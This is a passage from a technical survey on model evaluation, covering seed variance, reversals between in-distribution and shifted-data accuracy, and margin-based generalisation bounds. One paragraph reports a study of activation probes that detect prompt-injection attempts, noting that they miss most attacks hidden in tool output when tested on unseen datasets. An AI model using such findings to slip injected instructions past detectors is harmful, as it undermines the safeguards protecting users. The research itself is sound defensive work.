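Common Voice is also harder, and higher error rates vary more. To allow for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate. The result was 1.1 percent on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7 percent on difficult ones and 18.6 percent on Common Voice, so difficulty explains only part of the increase. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on most measures of unequal performance across groups of speakers.

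Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make an AI assistant ignore its instructions. Each classifier was a linear probe on the activations of a language model. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, and AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs in the wrong order had risen from 0.3 to 8.8 percent. (The held-out prompts came from only six datasets, but cross-validation on the whole collection gave almost the same AUC, 0.996.)

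Probes on four language models had nearly equal AUCs in cross-validation, from 0.996 to 0.999, but their AUCs on unseen datasets ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. On one dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of the attacks and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

One possible reason for the drop in accuracy is that many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the source. A separate probe identified the source dataset from the activations 89 percent of the time. But accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, in one case from 94.5 to 69.1 percent. Removing 14 features that looked specific to particular datasets changed AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop.

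### How much seed variation is noise

Some differences in accuracy between training runs don't carry over to new data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart in test accuracy, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.149 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

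The calculation behind this treats each run's mistakes as independent coin tosses. Suppose a share ε_i of runs gets image i wrong, and a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on the others. The variance of the test error across runs is then

(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

for n images. For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly the observed 0.149. Only the excess variance reflects real differences in accuracy on the underlying distribution. Since √(0.149² − 0.145²) is about 0.03, the runs' true accuracies hardly differ. Jordan's own estimate of their standard deviation is 0.033 points.

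The same reasoning applies to the BERT runs. Jordan proves a lower bound on this noise for calibrated training procedures. Calibrated means that if 30 percent of runs choose a class for some group of examples, that class is correct for 30 percent of the group. The variance is then at least the error rate divided by nk, where n is the number of test examples and k is the number of classes. With an error rate of 16 percent, 9,815 examples and three classes, the standard deviation is at least 0.23 percentage points. A hundred draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation typically span about 1.2 points, the entire range that McCoy and colleagues observed on MNLI. If calibration holds there, the 100 runs may be even more alike on MNLI than their scores suggest.

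Networks that are almost equally accurate on ImageNet can differ more on shifted data, and noise does not explain the differences. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on several distributions. It was 0.034 points on ImageNet itself, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, about 0.18 on two sets with a stronger shift and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. At 0.257, a group of 50 runs will usually include two that differ by more than a point. The standard deviation was far larger, 12 points, on the word-overlap part of HANS.

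Validation accuracy accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in the runs' accuracy on each of the other sets, including ImageNet-V2, so it was almost useless for finding the better runs. Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2. The two results are compatible because Miller's models differ widely in true ImageNet accuracy, while Jordan's runs differ mostly by noise. The runs' accuracy on drawings was also unrelated to their accuracy on ObjectNet, another shifted set.

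### Searching for a reversal

When models tie on validation accuracy, choosing the one with the best score is at worst no better than choosing at random, but it is worse than random when the models with higher validation accuracy do worse on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that such reversals are common within standard OOD test sets, but that averaging over the whole set hides them.

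Suppose three models have validation accuracies of 80, 85 and 90 percent, and we test them on 1,000 night photographs. These numbers are invented:

| Photographs | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy ones | 600 right | 600 right | 600 right |
| 250 that favour strong models | 100 right | 150 right | 200 right |
| 150 that favour weak models | 90 right | 75 right | 60 right |
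| All 1,000 | 79.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| The 750 left without the middle group | 92.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

Over all the photographs, the order matches the validation scores. On the 750 in the last row it is exactly reversed.

Salaudeen and colleagues' algorithm, OODSelect, searches for such subsets:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data and record each one's validation accuracy on the probit scale.
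2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)².

4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in setting the weights.

The correlation is Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely points follow a rising or falling line. The second term keeps the size of the subset near a chosen number S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. Fractional weights make it possible to use gradient descent, which is needed because there are too many subsets to try each one.

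On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the models trained on pictures from three camera sites and the OOD pictures came from a fourth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 over all 6,122 OOD pictures, and −0.77 on a selected 1,000, or 16 percent. For chest X-rays, where models decide whether an image shows any abnormality, it was 0.86 over a new hospital's images and −0.60 on a selected 77 percent of them. (The full results give −0.46 for a subset of the same size. With 70 percent of the images the correlation was −0.83, so the reversal itself isn't in doubt.)

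Pearson's correlation is sensitive to a few unusual models. Rank correlation depends only on the models' order, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to know. For each dataset, the table shows both correlations on the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as a reversal, meaning a subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Share selected | Pearson, all data | Pearson, subset | Rank, all data | Rank, subset |
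|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon tissue, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| VLCS photographs | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.61 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon tissue, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

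Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that using rank correlation does not change their findings. This holds for the X-rays and the comments, but on the sketches and at hospital 5 the rank correlation stays positive. On Terra Incognita, the 1,000-picture subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.77 has a rank correlation of only −0.22 (standard error 0.18), so a few models must account for most of the Pearson correlation.

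### Did the selection create the reversal?

One obvious objection is that OODSelect finds negative correlations because it searches for them. As one of several controls, Salaudeen and colleagues tested random subsets. These kept the positive correlation of the full data (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.89 for 1,000 wildlife photographs), so taking a subset does not by itself reverse the relationship.

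They also selected the examples that models most often got wrong, to test whether difficulty alone explains the reversals. For small subsets of X-rays the correlation was zero, which is not very informative, because if every model gets every example wrong, their accuracies don't vary. With 7,500 X-rays the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect's subset, and with 55,000 it was 0.84. So difficulty can produce a mild reversal in subsets of intermediate size, but it can't explain reversals as strong as those OODSelect found.

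The best answer to the objection is that all the correlations above come from held-out models, which OODSelect did not use to choose the examples, so it can't have produced them by exploiting the quirks of particular networks. The X-ray reversal was weaker but still present when the held-out models came from different families of architecture. The X-ray subset also wasn't skewed toward one answer, since 39 percent of its images showed no abnormality, compared with 38 percent of the full set.

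These controls show that the reversals are a repeatable property of the images and of this way of training models, but not how many images are responsible. In the invented example, the reversed subset contains 75 percent of all the photographs, but stronger models do worse on only 15 percent. Every model gets the other 60 percent right, which raises all the accuracies without changing their order. The 77 percent figure for X-rays could be inflated in the same way. A correlation also doesn't measure how much the models differ in accuracy, and it can be a perfect −1 even when they differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

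It is also unclear when a developer would encounter data like these subsets. Some pleural conditions were more common in an X-ray subset than in the full set (68 versus 61 percent), but most datasets had no comparable medical or demographic information. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe what distinguished the selected photographs, and the descriptions were inconsistent. OODSelect therefore shows that a good average can hide a reversal, but not how often a real change in conditions would cause one.

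### Reversals without selected examples

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) reports reversals found by varying the models instead of selecting examples. Across a more diverse set of models than earlier studies had used, ID and OOD accuracy no longer had a strong positive correlation on some real datasets. Researchers can miss such cases if they keep only the version of each network with the best validation score, because they discard versions with lower validation accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

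Errors in the training labels can also cause a reversal, as Sanyal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*. A flexible model can fit mislabelled training examples by using irrelevant details that happen to distinguish them. This may barely affect accuracy on familiar data, where those details vary little, but greatly reduce it on new data where they vary more.

For example, suppose a two-class model is right whenever its output margin is positive. On both old and new data, the margin has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93.3 percent. Longer training raises the mean to 2, but also makes the model use an irrelevant detail to fit the wrong labels. On old data, this adds independent variation to the margin with a standard deviation of 0.25, and accuracy rises to Φ(2/√(1 + 0.25²)), or 97.4 percent. On new data, the added standard deviation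 is 2, and accuracy falls to Φ(2/√(1 + 2²)), or 81.4 percent. A developer who stopped training at the best validation score would choose the longer-trained model, which is less accurate on new data.

### What separates these cases from the line

Validation accuracy predicts OOD accuracy better when the models being compared differ more in true ID accuracy. It predicts well across models that range from poor to excellent, but hardly at all across copies of one network trained with different random seeds.

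Whether validation accuracy misleads also depends on the mixture of examples in the new data. ImageNet-V2 contains many kinds of photograph in roughly the same proportions as the original validation set, so different models' weaknesses tend to average out. HANS isolates a few sentence patterns, and OODSelect is designed to select examples on which weaknesses don't average out. A real shift towards one kind of input, such as night scenes, could have a similar effect.

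A reversal also requires examples that the weaker model gets right and the stronger model gets wrong. Mania and Sra's idealised ordering has no such examples, and pairs of real ImageNet models have few. On a similar test set, these few can reverse the order only if the models are close in accuracy. A shift that makes such images much more common can reverse it even when the models are further apart.

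The training data affect how many such examples there are. If a cue that fails on the new data works throughout the training set, neither training nor validation penalises a model for using it. Using more varied data can help, as it did for the speech models, and so can strong augmentation, which reduced the spread on Camelyon17. A developer can measure how often tied models disagree on familiar data, but how often they will disagree after deployment depends on the new data.

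## The support vector machine argument for large margins

For linear classifiers, a large margin on the training examples limits the error on new examples from the same distribution. Later arguments about shifted data use parts of this theory, so it matters which of its steps hold only if the distribution stays the same.

### Hard and soft margins

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose training looks for the largest possible margin. Suppose that at least one linear classifier gets every training example right. Since the scale of w and b is arbitrary, we can require y(w·x + b) = 1 for the training example closest to the boundary. The smallest geometric margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w. Sutherland derives the hard-margin problem in this way:

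minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The solution is the max-margin classifier. Its weight vector is a combination of training inputs,

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where each αᵢ is zero or positive, and is positive only if example i lies exactly at the smallest distance from the boundary. The examples with positive αᵢ are the support vectors. For instance, take two positive examples at (2, 0) and (5, 1) and a negative one at (0, 0). The solution is w = (1, 0) and b = −1, a vertical line halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 0), with a margin of 1. The example at (5, 1) is 4 units from the line and is not a support vector, so deleting it would leave the classifier unchanged.

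A single mislabelled example can make the hard-margin problem unsolvable or force a very narrow margin. Cortes and Vapnik therefore introduced a soft-margin version in 1995, which allows example i to fall short by an amount ξᵢ and charges for it. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, write it in essentially this form:

minimise ‖w‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

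An example with ξᵢ between 0 and 1 is closer to the boundary than 1/‖w‖ but still on the correct side, and one with ξᵢ above 1 is on the wrong side. A small λ penalizes violations only lightly, which gives a wider margin with more examples that violate it.

### The perceptron mistake bound

The oldest theorem linking margins to mistakes concerns a simpler algorithm, the perceptron. It starts with w = 0 and takes the examples one at a time. Whenever it gets an example wrong, it adds yx to w. To keep the formulas short, the boundary passes through the origin from here on, so b = 0. (Giving every input an extra feature equal to 1 brings the offset back, with slightly different constants.)

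Novikoff proved in 1962 that if every input has length at most R, and some linear classifier with a weight vector v of length 1 has a margin of at least γ on every example, then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) presents the proof in a few lines, comparing two quantities after the perceptron has made M mistakes.

- Each mistake adds y(v·x) to v·w, and this is at least γ. After M mistakes, v·w is at least Mγ.
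- Each mistake changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative because w got the example wrong, so ‖w‖² grows by at most R² each time. After M mistakes, ‖w‖ is at most R√M.

Since v has length 1, v·w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, no matter how many examples it processes. The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the examples, as long as one linear classifier has a margin of 0.1 on all of them.

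### From mistakes to expected error

Converting a number of mistakes into an error rate requires an assumption about where the examples come from. Suppose we draw n + 1 examples independently from P, train on the first n, and test on the last. Because the examples all come from the same distribution, any of them could equally well have been the last. The expected error of the trained classifier is therefore the expected fraction of mistakes when each of the n + 1 examples in turn is left out of training and used as the test.

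An SVM can make such a mistake only on a support vector, because leaving out any other example doesn't change the classifier, which gets that example right. The expected error is thus at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n + 1. The margin gives another limit. The weights αᵢ add up to ‖w‖², which is 1/γ², and one can show that the retrained classifier gets a left-out example wrong only if that example's weight was at least 1/R². At most R²/γ² examples can have so much weight, so the expected error is at most the expected value of

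(R²/γ²) / (n + 1),

where R and γ refer to all n + 1 examples. According to Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis first stated this bound in 1974.

With R = 1, n = 10,000 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 100/10,001, or about 1 percent. With a margin of 0.01, it is 10,000/10,001, or nearly 100 percent. Random guessing between two classes is wrong half the time, so the bound is useful only for margins above about 0.014.

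The perceptron has a similar guarantee. *Online Classification Using a Voted RDA Method* (2013) describes a method of Freund and Schapire that stops the perceptron after each number of training examples from 0 to n and takes a majority vote of the n + 1 resulting classifiers on the new input. If the perceptron makes E mistakes on average in a sequence of n + 1 examples, then on average E of these votes are wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least half of the votes are wrong, and the probability of that is at most 2E/(n + 1).

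### A guarantee for a single training set

These are averages over possible training sets, but a developer has only one. In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) found an argument that gives a sharp guarantee with high confidence, and Hanneke and Kontorovich applied it to margins. The argument is easiest to follow for a perceptron that cycles through the training set until it completes a pass without a mistake. With 10,000 examples, R = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes over all the passes, so its final weights depend on at most 100 examples.

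1. Before looking at the data, cut the training set into 200 blocks of 50. The examples that mattered lie in at most 100 blocks.
2. Train on 100 blocks that include all of these. The result is the same classifier, because the perceptron changes only when it makes a mistake. The other 5,000 examples played no part in training, and the classifier gets all of them right.
3. A classifier with true error ε gets 5,000 fresh examples right with probability at most e^(−5000ε). There are fewer than 4¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 blocks out of 200, so by the union bound the probability that any choice produces such a lucky classifier is below 4¹⁰⁰·e^(−5000ε).

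Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = 2.8 percent. In effect, with a large margin, half the training set can serve as validation data, and the union bound accounts for not knowing in advance which half.

### Bounds for every classifier with a given margin

The guarantees so far apply to particular training algorithms. In 1999 Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bounds that cover every linear classifier at once, however someone found it. For R = 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier whose margin is at least γ on all n training examples has an error of at most

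c·( ln²(n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. For other values of R, γ becomes γ/R. They also proved a version that allows exceptions. If s is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, then the error is at most

s + c·√( ln²(n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

This version uses the margin distribution instead of the smallest margin. Choosing a larger γ increases s but shrinks the second term.

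Several later papers tightened these bounds, and Larsen and Schalburg finished the job in 2025. Their bound is

s + c·( √( s·( ln(e/s)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

With no exceptions (s = 0), a margin of 0.1 and n = 10,000, the main term is 0.056, compared with 0.85 in the 1999 bound, before multiplying by the constants. A 2020 lower bound by Grønlund and others shows that only the constants can be improved, because for a suitable distribution, some classifier with the given margin has an error of that order. The logarithm is needed to cover every such classifier, since the average bound for the SVM doesn't have one.

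Sutherland proves a looser bound with explicit constants. If γ is fixed before seeing the data and every training margin is at least γ, the error is at most 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The table compares the guarantees for R = 1 and n = 10,000. A dash means the bound is trivial or doesn't apply.

| Smallest margin | R²/γ² | SVM, expected error | Perceptron, 95% confidence | Any linear classifier, 95% confidence |
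|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.25% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 0.04 | 625 | 6.2% | 17% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | – | – | – |

A validation set is usually better for measuring accuracy on P, since its precision doesn't depend on the margin. The margin bounds are interesting because they offer a reason why one classifier should do better than another.

### Why dimension drops out

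None of these bounds contains the number of features. The perceptron proof shows why, because it uses only the lengths and inner products of vectors, which R and γ already bound.

Guarantees based on the number of features d also exist. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the SVM's error is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so with 10,000 photographs this bound guarantees nothing. Hanneke and Kontorovich note that, for R = 1, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below a constant times min(d, 1/γ²)/n. A margin of 0.1 therefore makes a problem with 150,528 features about as hard as one with 100.

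Larsen and Schalburg make this reduction explicit in a proof that builds on the one by Grønlund and others. They multiply w and all the inputs by the same random matrix, which shortens each of them to k numbers. The product w·x then changes by more than ε with probability at most e^(−ε²k/c). If every margin is at least γ, changes smaller than γ don't flip any answers, so a k of about 1/γ² times a logarithm is enough. Rounding the shortened w to a grid leaves only about e^(ck) different classifiers, and the union bound applies to a finite list. A smaller margin requires more precision, and therefore a larger k and a longer list.

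Dimension can still affect the bound through R. A photograph with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 388. Extra features that lengthen the inputs without widening the margin make the bound worse.

### The confusion about VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points to which the set can give every possible labelling. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't do this for any four points. For linear classifiers with d features and an offset, it is d + 1. Textbooks often shorten the theory to say that a large margin means a low VC dimension, which in turn means a low error on new data. The first of these claims is wrong if it refers to linear classifiers in general, because their VC dimension depends only on the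 number of features.

The VC dimension describes the whole set of classifiers from which training chooses. Finding a wide margin on one dataset doesn't remove any classifier from that set, so the VC dimension is still d + 1. We also can't simply restrict the set to "large-margin classifiers", because the same line can have a wide margin on one dataset and a narrow one on another.

*How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?* (Mount, 2015) traces the claim in its title to Vapnik's 1998 book. One theorem in the book limits the VC dimension to roughly 1 + R²/γ², but its proof measures the margin over the training examples together with all the inputs the classifier will ever receive. A later theorem in the book omits this condition, and Mount found no proof that justifies the omission. The condition is impractical. Future inputs may lie much closer to the boundary than any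 training example, and a developer who took the condition literally would have to retrain for each new input.

One repair is to count only labellings that linear classifiers can produce with a margin of at least γ. The fat-shattering dimension is the largest number of points for which they can produce every labelling with this margin. The perceptron bound limits it to (R/γ)². Suppose k points have this property. If we show them to the perceptron one at a time and give each point the label it did not predict, it makes k mistakes. But some linear classifier has a margin of at least γ on the resulting labelling, so by the perceptron bound k is at most (R/γ)².

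The other repair is needed because the margin is unknown before training. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and others published data-dependent bounds for this purpose in 1998. Sutherland's version uses a list of possible margins, each half the one before, and divides the permitted failure probability among them. All the bounds then hold together, so the developer can use the one that matches the margin achieved in training. In the example with a margin of 0.1, this raises the guaranteed limit from 21 to 43 percent.

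### Boosting and the smallest margin

In 1999, Breiman used boosting to test whether increasing the smallest margin is enough to reduce errors on new data. Boosting trains many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees, and combines them by a weighted vote. An example's margin is the share of the vote for the correct class minus the share for the wrong one. Schapire and others had argued in 1998 that large margins explain the success of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm.

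Breiman proved a sharper bound based on the smallest margin alone, and designed an algorithm called arc-gv to maximise it. *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019) recounts that arc-gv had better margins than AdaBoost on 98 percent of the training data but a higher test error. Breiman concluded that the margin theory had failed.

Reyzin and Schapire replied to Breiman in 2006. Breiman had tried to keep the trees equally complex by giving them the same number of leaves, but *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) reports that arc-gv's trees were much deeper than AdaBoost's. The margin bounds for voting also depend on how complex the individual voters are, so the comparison was unfair. Reyzin and Schapire repeated it with decision stumps, which are trees with one split and two leaves. Arc-gv's smallest margin was still larger than AdaBoost's, but AdaBoost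 had larger margins on almost all the other examples and did better on new data.

The bounds that allow exceptions show how this can happen. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 0.1 on every training example, while another has 0.05 on 1 percent of them and 0.4 on the rest. The first has the larger minimum margin. For the second we can set γ = 0.3, which makes s 1 percent but reduces 1/(γ²n) to one-ninth of its value at γ = 0.1.

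The reply saves the margin theory, but not the smallest margin as a predictor, because arc-gv performed worse even when the voters were equally simple. It also doesn't settle which summary of the margin distribution to use instead. Reyzin and Schapire suggested maximising the average or the median. Shen and Li's MD-Boost (2010), described in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance* (2019), tries to raise the average and reduce the variance. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) provides some direct support for the theory. It used a single algorithm to avoid differences between algorithms, and found that larger margins went with better generalisation in at least some cases.

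### When only near-maximal margins work

Classical bounds on a classifier's error improve gradually as the margin grows. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, found settings in which the actual error on new data changes much more abruptly. In their linear setting, one direction of the input carries the label, with a value of +1 or −1. Every other direction contains only noise, of typical size σ. There are many more directions than training examples, so a classifier can separate the training set by memorising its noise.

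Their approximations give the following margins for 10,000 training examples, 4 million features and σ = 0.1. A classifier that uses only the informative direction has a margin of 1, and one that uses only memorised noise has a margin of about 2. The max-margin classifier combines the two, with weights of 0.45 on the informative direction and 0.89 on the memorised one, so its margin is about 0.45 × 1 + 0.89 × 2 = 2.24.

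A new example has fresh noise that is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise, so the memorised part contributes only about ±0.09 to the example's margin, while the informative part still contributes 0.45. The max-margin classifier gets practically every new example right, even though most of its training margin comes from memorisation.

If the informative direction has a weight of −0.3 and the memorised direction has a weight of 0.95, the classifier treats the informative direction as evidence for the wrong class. It still classifies every training example correctly, with a training margin of about −0.3 + 1.91 = 1.61, which is 72 percent of the maximum. On new examples the margin is about −0.3 ± 0.1, so the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong.

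No bound of the classical form can properly distinguish these two classifiers. If a bound proportional to 1/γ² allows for an error of nearly 100 percent at 72 percent of the maximum margin, then at the maximum it is still about 0.72², or 52 percent. Glasgow and colleagues prove this more generally for bounds proportional to any fixed power of 1/γ. They also prove that, in this setting, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has a low error when σ is small. Similar results hold for a two-layer network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

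These distributions are artificial, with far more features than examples, and although Glasgow and colleagues' argument allows for the failing classifier, ordinary training would be unlikely to find it. Still, the example shows that the size of a margin can mean little unless we know how large a margin was possible on the same training set. It is therefore relevant that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards max-margin solutions in some settings.

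### The step that needs the same distribution

Every guarantee in this theory assumes that new examples come from the training distribution P, but the geometric steps don't need that assumption. The perceptron's limit of (R/γ)² mistakes holds for any sequence of examples with the required margin, and the limit on an SVM's leave-one-out errors holds for any separable dataset.

The leave-one-out argument assumes that the test example could equally well have been any of the n + 1 examples, which isn't true when the test example comes from a different distribution. Suppose 10,000 of the examples are daytime photographs and the last is a night scene. With R = 1 and a margin of 0.1 on all 10,001, at most 100 of them can still cause a mistake when left out. But the night scene may be one of those 100 every time, and then the error at night is 100 percent, well above the argument's bound of 1 percent.

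The other proofs fail at the corresponding step if the new data come from Q. The block argument uses the 5,000 unused examples to stand in for new data, but those examples were not drawn from Q. The proofs of the bounds for all linear classifiers replace the share of training examples that have small margins by the probability that a new example has a small margin, and that replacement is no longer valid.

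The perceptron bound can still apply after a shift. If a single linear classifier has a margin of 0.1 on the day and night photographs together, a perceptron that keeps learning makes at most 100 mistakes on the whole sequence. But it needs the correct label after each mistake at night. A classifier whose training ended during the day doesn't get those labels, and the theory doesn't limit how many night photographs it gets wrong.

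## Margins in deep networks and error on the same distribution

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary has a simple formula, in which the length of w is the only measure of scale. A deep network has no such formula and no single measure of scale, so researchers must choose how to approximate the distance, which layer to measure it in, and what to divide it by. Their results depend heavily on these choices. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers tested on new images from the training distribution.

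### The distance to a curved boundary

Take an input x with correct class i, and let j be some other class. Write g(x) for the score of class i minus the score of class j. For these two classes, the input margin is the length of the smallest δ for which

g(x + δ) = 0.

If g is linear, its gradient ∇g is the same everywhere, and the shortest path to the boundary runs straight against it. In a network, the gradient varies with the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the nearest boundary point may lie in a different piece from x, and a large network has far too many pieces to check one by one.

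Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, therefore replace g near x with a linear function:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + δ·∇g(x).

The right-hand side is zero when δ·∇g(x) = −g(x). For a δ of given length, the product δ·∇g(x) is largest in size when δ lies along the gradient, and it then equals ‖δ‖ times ‖∇g(x)‖. The shortest δ that reaches zero therefore has length

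|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖.

This is the first-order margin. The same argument applies if we measure a change by the largest alteration to any single pixel instead of by its length, except that we then divide by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. To get the margin at a hidden layer, we replace x with that layer's activations.

The approximation can be quite inaccurate. Suppose that along the line to the boundary the score difference is t² − 1, and the example is at t = 3. The boundary is at t = 1, so the true distance is 2. At the example, the score difference is 8 and the gradient is 6, so the estimate is 8/6, or about 1.33. Repeating the calculation from the new point raises the total to 1.87, and a third step raises it to 1.99. But a more accurate distance isn't necessarily more useful for predicting test accuracy. Mouton and colleagues found that the one-step estimate of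 the input margin predicted it better than the repeated estimate did.

### A margin bound for networks

Output margins can be computed without a gradient, but they have to be normalised. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) bases its normaliser on the Lipschitz constant, the most that the network's output can change per unit of change in its input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix A, written ‖A‖σ, is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two sets of activations, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant.

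For example, if three layers have spectral norms of 2, 3 and 1, moving an input by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.6. The difference between two scores changes by at most √2 × 0.6, or about 0.85, so an example with an output margin above 0.85 has an input margin of at least 0.1. In general, the output margin divided by the product of the spectral norms is, up to a factor of √2, a guaranteed minimum for the input margin.

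Bartlett and colleagues' full normaliser, the spectral complexity, multiplies this product by a correction. For a ReLU network with L weight matrices and no offsets it is

R = (∏ ‖Aᵢ‖σ) · ( Σ (bᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖σ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where bᵢ adds up the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all the units in layer i. Suppose every input has length at most 1, and let s be the share of the n training examples with an output margin of γ or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network has an error of at most

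s + c·( R·ln(W)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

for every positive γ. Here W is the size of the widest layer, counting the input, and c stands for constants and further logarithms. The bound has the same form as the classical ones that allow exceptions, with R/γ in place of 1/γ.

Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both γ and R, so the ratio stays the same. Doubling one layer and halving the next changes neither γ nor R, but it does change a margin divided by a power of ‖w‖. Rescaling a single unit can still change R. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, the bound would be invalid without a normaliser, because scaling up the weights would then make the guaranteed error arbitrarily small.

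Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the real labels and once with random ones. The network fitted both sets of labels perfectly, although nothing learned from random labels could help on new images. The raw output margins had similar distributions in both cases, but after division by R, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins were also much larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to classify, than on CIFAR-10. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but the ratio of that product to the margin did not keep growing.

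The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for such networks because the product of the layers' spectral norms grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, contribute a factor of 1,024. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1, that factor alone pushes the bound above 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) uses an all-layer margin to try to avoid the exponential growth. This margin measures the smallest simultaneous disturbance of all layers that would change the classification.

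Later studies mostly set the guarantee aside and tested whether such quantities rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. In this literature, a "complexity measure" is any quantity computed from a network and its training data for which a lower value should predict a smaller generalisation gap (*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, 2024). An inverse margin is one example.

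### Predicting the gap from several layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used first-order margins at several layers. They trained 216 convolutional networks with nine layers on CIFAR-10, varying width, dropout, weight decay, batch normalisation and data augmentation. Some of the networks had 20 percent of their training labels corrupted. The generalisation gap ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points. For each network they then took these steps:

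1. Compute the first-order margin of every correctly classified training example at the input and at three hidden layers.
2. Divide each layer's margins by the square root of the total variance of its activations.
3. Summarise each layer's margins by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and a low and a high value that exclude outliers.
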